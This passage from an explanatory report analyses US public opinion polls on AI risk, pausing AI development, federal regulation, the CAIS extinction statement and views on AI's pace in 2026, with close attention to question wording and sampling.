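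The Prolific sample may also have contributed, and the data don't show how much each difference mattered. The claim that Americans expected more good than harm from AI is therefore much less certain than the finding that few worried about it a lot. Three-option polls have given similar results over the years. Monmouth found in 2015 that 11% expected more good than harm, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports 9%, with 52% expecting equal amounts and 39% expecting more harm.

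### Ethical concerns and catastrophic risks

People who campaign about AI sometimes argue over whether attention to human extinction distracts from present harms such as biased algorithms. In 2025, Pulse tested whether the public sees a conflict by having 2,818 people, about half of the sample, rate their agreement with statements about AI on a scale from -3 to +3.

Everyone in this group saw a statement that AI poses a significant danger and another that its development should speed up. To test the effect of wording, the researchers also randomly showed half of the group a statement of concern about ethical issues such as bias and privacy, and the other half a version that put these issues ahead of more "speculative" harms.

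| Statement | Average agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, on their own | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethical concerns over speculative harms | 1.0 |
| AI development should accelerate | -0.3 |

The gap between 1.4 and 1.0 is easier to interpret than the gaps between pollsters, because both groups came from the same survey and only the wording differed. People agreed less when agreeing meant ranking one kind of harm above another. Agreement with the ethics statement also correlated more strongly with agreement about danger when the statement made no comparison. Jamie E and David_Moss conclude that the public worries about both kinds of harm.

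The correlations support them. In 2024, when Pulse used only the version of the ethics statement with the comparison, agreement with it correlated at 0.49 with agreement about danger (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Some people agree with almost any statement, which could by itself create a positive correlation, but that should have made agreement with acceleration correlate positively with the other two as well. Those correlations were negative, at -0.18 with ethics and -0.34 with danger.

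Still, an average of 1.0 means that people tended to agree with putting ethical issues first. Holding one concern doesn't make a person reject the other, but the two might compete if the public had to choose where to spend money or political effort.

People can also agree that AI is dangerous without worrying much about it. In the same survey, average agreement with the danger statement was 1.2, but a majority worried little or not at all. Some of that agreement may have been about policy, because in 2024 Jamie E and David_Moss described the statement as also calling for research, regulation or pauses in development. Someone who thought the danger was remote but liked regulation could have agreed with it.

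### Concern and excitement

Pew Research Center has a longer series that continues into 2026. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results:

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
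|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Both pollsters use the phrase "daily life", but Pew asks about AI that people encounter in daily life, while Rethink Priorities asks about worry that people feel in daily life. Pew's question also measures the balance between concern and excitement rather than the strength of either. A mildly uneasy person with no enthusiasm for AI therefore counts as "more concerned", and a person who is both frightened and thrilled counts as "equally both".

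In summer 2024, 51% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, but only about 40% worried about it at least a fair amount. If both estimates are right, at least a tenth of adults were more concerned than excited yet worried little or not at all.

The trends differ as well. Pew's figure jumped between December 2022 and August 2023 and has barely moved since. Changed wording doesn't explain the jump, because Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists a different wording only for 2021. The largest shift in Rethink Priorities' series came between June 2023 and summer 2024, mostly after Pew's jump. The change of panel could explain this. But people who were already more concerned than excited may also have started to worry more, which wouldn't change their answer to Pew's question.

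Pew's overall figure stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, but the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who said AI does more harm than good also rose, from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Adults aged 18 to 24 were one of only two demographic groups that leaned slightly towards accelerating AI in Pulse's 2025 wave, but that result may already be out of date.

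## Support for a pause, regulation and the CAIS statement

In April 2023, most US adults worried little about AI, but Elsey and Moss estimated that 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed one. A YouGov poll that month had found more support with a differently worded question.

### The pause questions

In its first poll, YouGov told respondents that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had signed the open letter calling for a pause and that they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked respondents whether they supported or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development".

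This introduction gives respondents a reason to support a pause but none to oppose one, which could persuade them. It could also create a demand effect, where respondents change their answers because of cues about what the questioner wants or expects.

YouGov tested this in its second poll by randomly giving each respondent one of three versions. One had no introduction, one repeated the original introduction, and one added that critics said the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits".

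Elsey and Moss also tried to reduce demand effects. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, described an opposing view held by "other technology leaders", and let people answer that they were neutral.

| Poll (April 2023) | Arguments given | Support | Oppose | Neither | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | For a pause | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
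| YouGov, second poll | None | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, second poll | For a pause | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, second poll | Both sides | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities | Both sides | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

YouGov's "neither" figures were calculated by subtracting support and opposition from 100%. Rethink Priorities' 24% consists of 20% who were neutral and 4% who didn't know. Elsey and Moss give the lowest support in YouGov's second poll as 58% rather than 57%, probably because of rounding.

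Only the three versions in YouGov's second poll form an experiment. Chance decided who saw which version, so the groups should differ only by luck. With 1,000 respondents, each group had about 333 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly:

**1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 333) ≈ 5.4 percentage points**

The margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 7.6 points, and weighting would make it somewhat larger, so the four-point difference between 57% and 61% could easily be due to chance. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely, but its results are still consistent with the one-sided introduction adding ten points to support.

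Support changed more between two polls with the same wording than it did when the wording was altered. It fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance because the first poll had over 20,000 respondents. YouGov notes that it ran the first poll shortly after the letter came out. It also changed the question order and surveyed only citizens the second time.

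### Why Rethink Priorities found less support

Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral wording may explain the lower support. YouGov's experiment provides little evidence for this, because adding the critics' argument lowered support by only one point. However, respondents may find opposition from "other technology leaders" more persuasive than opposition from unnamed critics, and "some" signatories sound less impressive than a thousand.

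The neutral option probably explains part of the gap. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 76% of adults took a side, compared with 80% of those who saw both arguments in YouGov's. If that 76% had split three to one in favour, as YouGov's respondents did, support would have been 57%. On this calculation, the neutral option accounts for three of the nine points between Rethink Priorities' 51% and YouGov's 60%.

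The neutral option in Rethink Priorities' survey could account for more of the difference. YouGov found that frequent users of AI tools were much less likely to be unsure about a pause, and Prolific has many such users. Without a neutral option, Rethink Priorities' respondents might have taken sides more often than YouGov's did. But a neutral option should reduce both support and opposition, and opposition was five points higher in Rethink Priorities' survey. The wording or the sample must also have contributed, unless the difference in opposition was due to chance.

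Despite these differences, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version. Elsey and Moss also found more support than opposition in every demographic group they examined. It is less clear what a "pause" would mean in practice, since the letter asked researchers to stop work themselves and the question doesn't mention enforcement. A commenter in the forum discussion of YouGov's first poll cited an Ipsos survey in which 44% supported a temporary government ban on using AI systems until they were better understood. The lower figure is unsurprising, because a ban on use goes much further than a pause in developing some systems.

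### Who supported a pause

The oldest adults were the most supportive of a pause, even though they were the least inclined to think extinction from AI at all likely. They were also more sceptical than younger people that AI would ever become more intelligent than humans. Women shared this scepticism but were more supportive of a pause than men, who were about one and a half times as likely to oppose it.

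In a regression on the whole sample, though, people were more likely to support a pause if they worried more about AI, expected more harm from it or thought extinction within 50 years more likely. Those who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. The regression controlled for demographics and other attitudes to AI, but these are still correlations, so they don't show that raising someone's estimate of the risk would change their mind about a pause.

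### Regulation by a federal agency

Elsey and Moss also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. They estimated that 70% of adults would say yes and 21% no, with 9% unsure.

Other pollsters got results well above and well below this. Monmouth used nearly the same wording in January 2023 and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. In November 2022, a poll of 2,050 adults by Harris and the research organisation MITRE found 82% support for government regulation. The Harris-MITRE question is less comparable because people can want some regulation without wanting a new agency or an approval process like the FDA's.

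The 15-point gap with Monmouth is harder to explain, and it is much too large to be chance. Monmouth's respondents were far more pessimistic about AI than Rethink Priorities', and in Elsey and Moss's regression people who expected more good than harm were more likely to oppose regulation. Monmouth should therefore have found more support for regulation, but it found less. Adults reached by telephone at random may trust federal agencies less than people who take surveys on Prolific, even after adjusting for party. Opinion may also have shifted between January and April, as ChatGPT and the pause letter brought AI into the news.

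Democrats were more likely than Republicans and independents to favour regulation, but Elsey and Moss found no such difference in support for a pause. They suggest that people may have pictured researchers pausing voluntarily, without government involvement. Republicans may also have disliked the comparison with the FDA in particular. After controlling for other attitudes, Elsey and Moss found no robust link between support for regulation and either worry or belief in extinction, so support for regulation in a poll is weak evidence that people fear extinction from AI.

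More recent polling suggests that a majority still wants more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all said so. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 70% from 2023, since "too little" depends on what people think the government has already done.

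### Agreement with the CAIS statement

In June 2023, Jamie E and David_Moss showed respondents the CAIS statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They asked each person whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it.

| Question | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
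| Agree or disagree | 59% | 12% | 26% |
| Support or oppose | 58% | 18% | 22% |

Jamie E and David_Moss varied which question came first, so that any effect of one answer on the next would influence both questions about equally. They also randomised whether the positive or negative answers were listed first. The near-identical results make it unlikely that the majority depended on the word "agree". Some people who disagreed with the statement seem to have been neutral when asked about support, perhaps because they thought it was exaggerated but harmless.

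A majority of every age group supported the statement, though adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with or oppose it. Their beliefs about extinction would suggest the opposite, since younger people considered it more likely.

The CAIS statement proposes no policy and mentions no trade-offs, so it is easy to agree with. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can still think preventing it should be a priority. Jamie E and David_Moss warn that people who agree with the statement may not support policies that would actually treat AI as on a par with pandemics or nuclear weapons. They add that people who reject the comparison might still support particular measures to reduce the risk.

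### Why some people disagreed

In the follow-up study, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to Prolific users who hadn't taken part in its earlier AI surveys and asked them whether they agreed and why. 342 of them disagreed, and Lance Bush sorted their comments into themes. David Moss then reviewed the sorting and coded the comments a second time. A comment could count towards several themes.

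| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

The most common reason for disagreeing stems partly from the statement's wording, which prompts people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one person wrote. Rethink Priorities notes that people who object to the comparison may still want action on AI, and that naming other threats could provoke a backlash. It could have tested the comparison's effect by showing a random half of respondents a version without it.

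Many people brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. On the forum version, one reader commented that this omission was probably the statement's biggest problem, because it made the authors seem to ignore an obvious danger. Another guessed that including it would have put off people on the right and also people on the left, who might feel it diminished the issue. Moss replied that nobody seemed to know which effect would be larger, and that this could be tested cheaply with a survey experiment.

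In many of the "not yet" comments, respondents treated the weakness of current AI as reason enough not to make it a priority. One, for example, couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Rethink Priorities was struck by how rarely respondents explained why a future danger needed no preparation now, though they may have assumed there would be time to respond later.

Younger respondents were much more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43.3% against 27.8%). "Older" here means above the median age of 30, so the result is little evidence about retired people. Rethink Priorities found the difference while exploring the data and recommends checking it in a larger sample. Older respondents were more likely to say that AI wouldn't cause extinction (28.4% against 19.1%), but that difference was barely statistically significant and could easily be a fluke, because the study tested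 many themes and groups.

The 23% covers only people who disagreed with the statement and gave as their reason that they didn't believe AI could cause extinction. Moss explained this after one reader took the figure to mean that only 23% of people hold that view. The coders counted only what people explicitly wrote, so "AI is nothing to worry about" would not have counted as denying extinction. The June survey is a better measure of disbelief in the wider public. In it, 13% gave a zero chance of extinction and around 30% gave 4% or less.

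People don't always know why they hold an opinion. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that respondents' explanations may be rationalisations, and that answering someone's stated objection might not change their mind. One commenter suspected that people mostly follow what others like them believe, and that having too many "nerdy white men" as messengers hurts efforts to raise concern about AI risk. Moss thought this didn't fit well with the finding that women supported a pause and regulation more than men did, but agreed that an experiment with different messengers would be worthwhile.

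### Do the answers reflect real opinions?

Few Americans probably had a settled view on pausing AI development before pollsters asked them about it in 2023. In the forum discussion of YouGov's first poll, one commenter argued that such questions always produce answers that don't reflect real beliefs. On this view, new wording would easily change the answers, and they wouldn't affect how anyone votes.

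Another commenter largely agreed but thought the results still mattered. They argued that most people lack firm beliefs on most political topics, so there may be no "real" opinion for a better poll to uncover. But polls can show how people are likely to react if the issue becomes prominent, and politicians may pay attention to that.

The evidence from 2023 supports parts of both arguments. If the answers had been very easy to sway, YouGov's three versions should have produced larger differences, although its groups were too small to detect modest ones. In the follow-up study, many people who disagreed with the CAIS statement gave a specific reason. But people can make up reasons as easily as opinions. Those who agreed often just repeated that AI was risky. Their agreement may reflect a general feeling that caution is sensible, which would produce steady majorities across polls even if people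 had no considered view of the policy. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would have shown how stable their answers were.

AI was much more prominent by 2026, so later polls provide a rough check on the prediction that people would favour restraint once they heard more about AI.

### Opinion on slowing AI in 2026

In February 2026, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said about the right pace, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

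*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar result from an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, recruits its panel by probability sampling and ran the poll on 24–28 September. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

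The two polls give no evidence that September's alarming news made more people think AI was moving too fast. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought so was lower in AP-NORC's poll (65%) than in Pew's (75%). But this isn't good evidence of a fall either, because almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave an opinion, and unsure people may have picked "about right".

People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a particular remedy. Quinnipiac University Poll came closer to asking about remedies in September, when it offered four options for what US AI companies should do. It found that 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise summarized a poll that month as showing that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it".

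Support for stopping seems to depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which published the 2023 pause letter, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. That is about twice Quinnipiac's 30%, although the polls were almost a year apart. Someone who prefers a slowdown can still support a pause when asked about it alone, but Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose one option. The Future of Life Institute also found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both.

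Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. This is stronger evidence of support for restraint than agreement with the CAIS statement, because respondents were told of a possible drawback. However, the question didn't mention any specific consequence of slower development, such as losing a lead over China.

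Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart on the pace of AI. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. President Trump has argued that competition with China is a reason not to slow down, which could have influenced Republicans. But two polls by different organisations aren't enough to show that the gap has widened.
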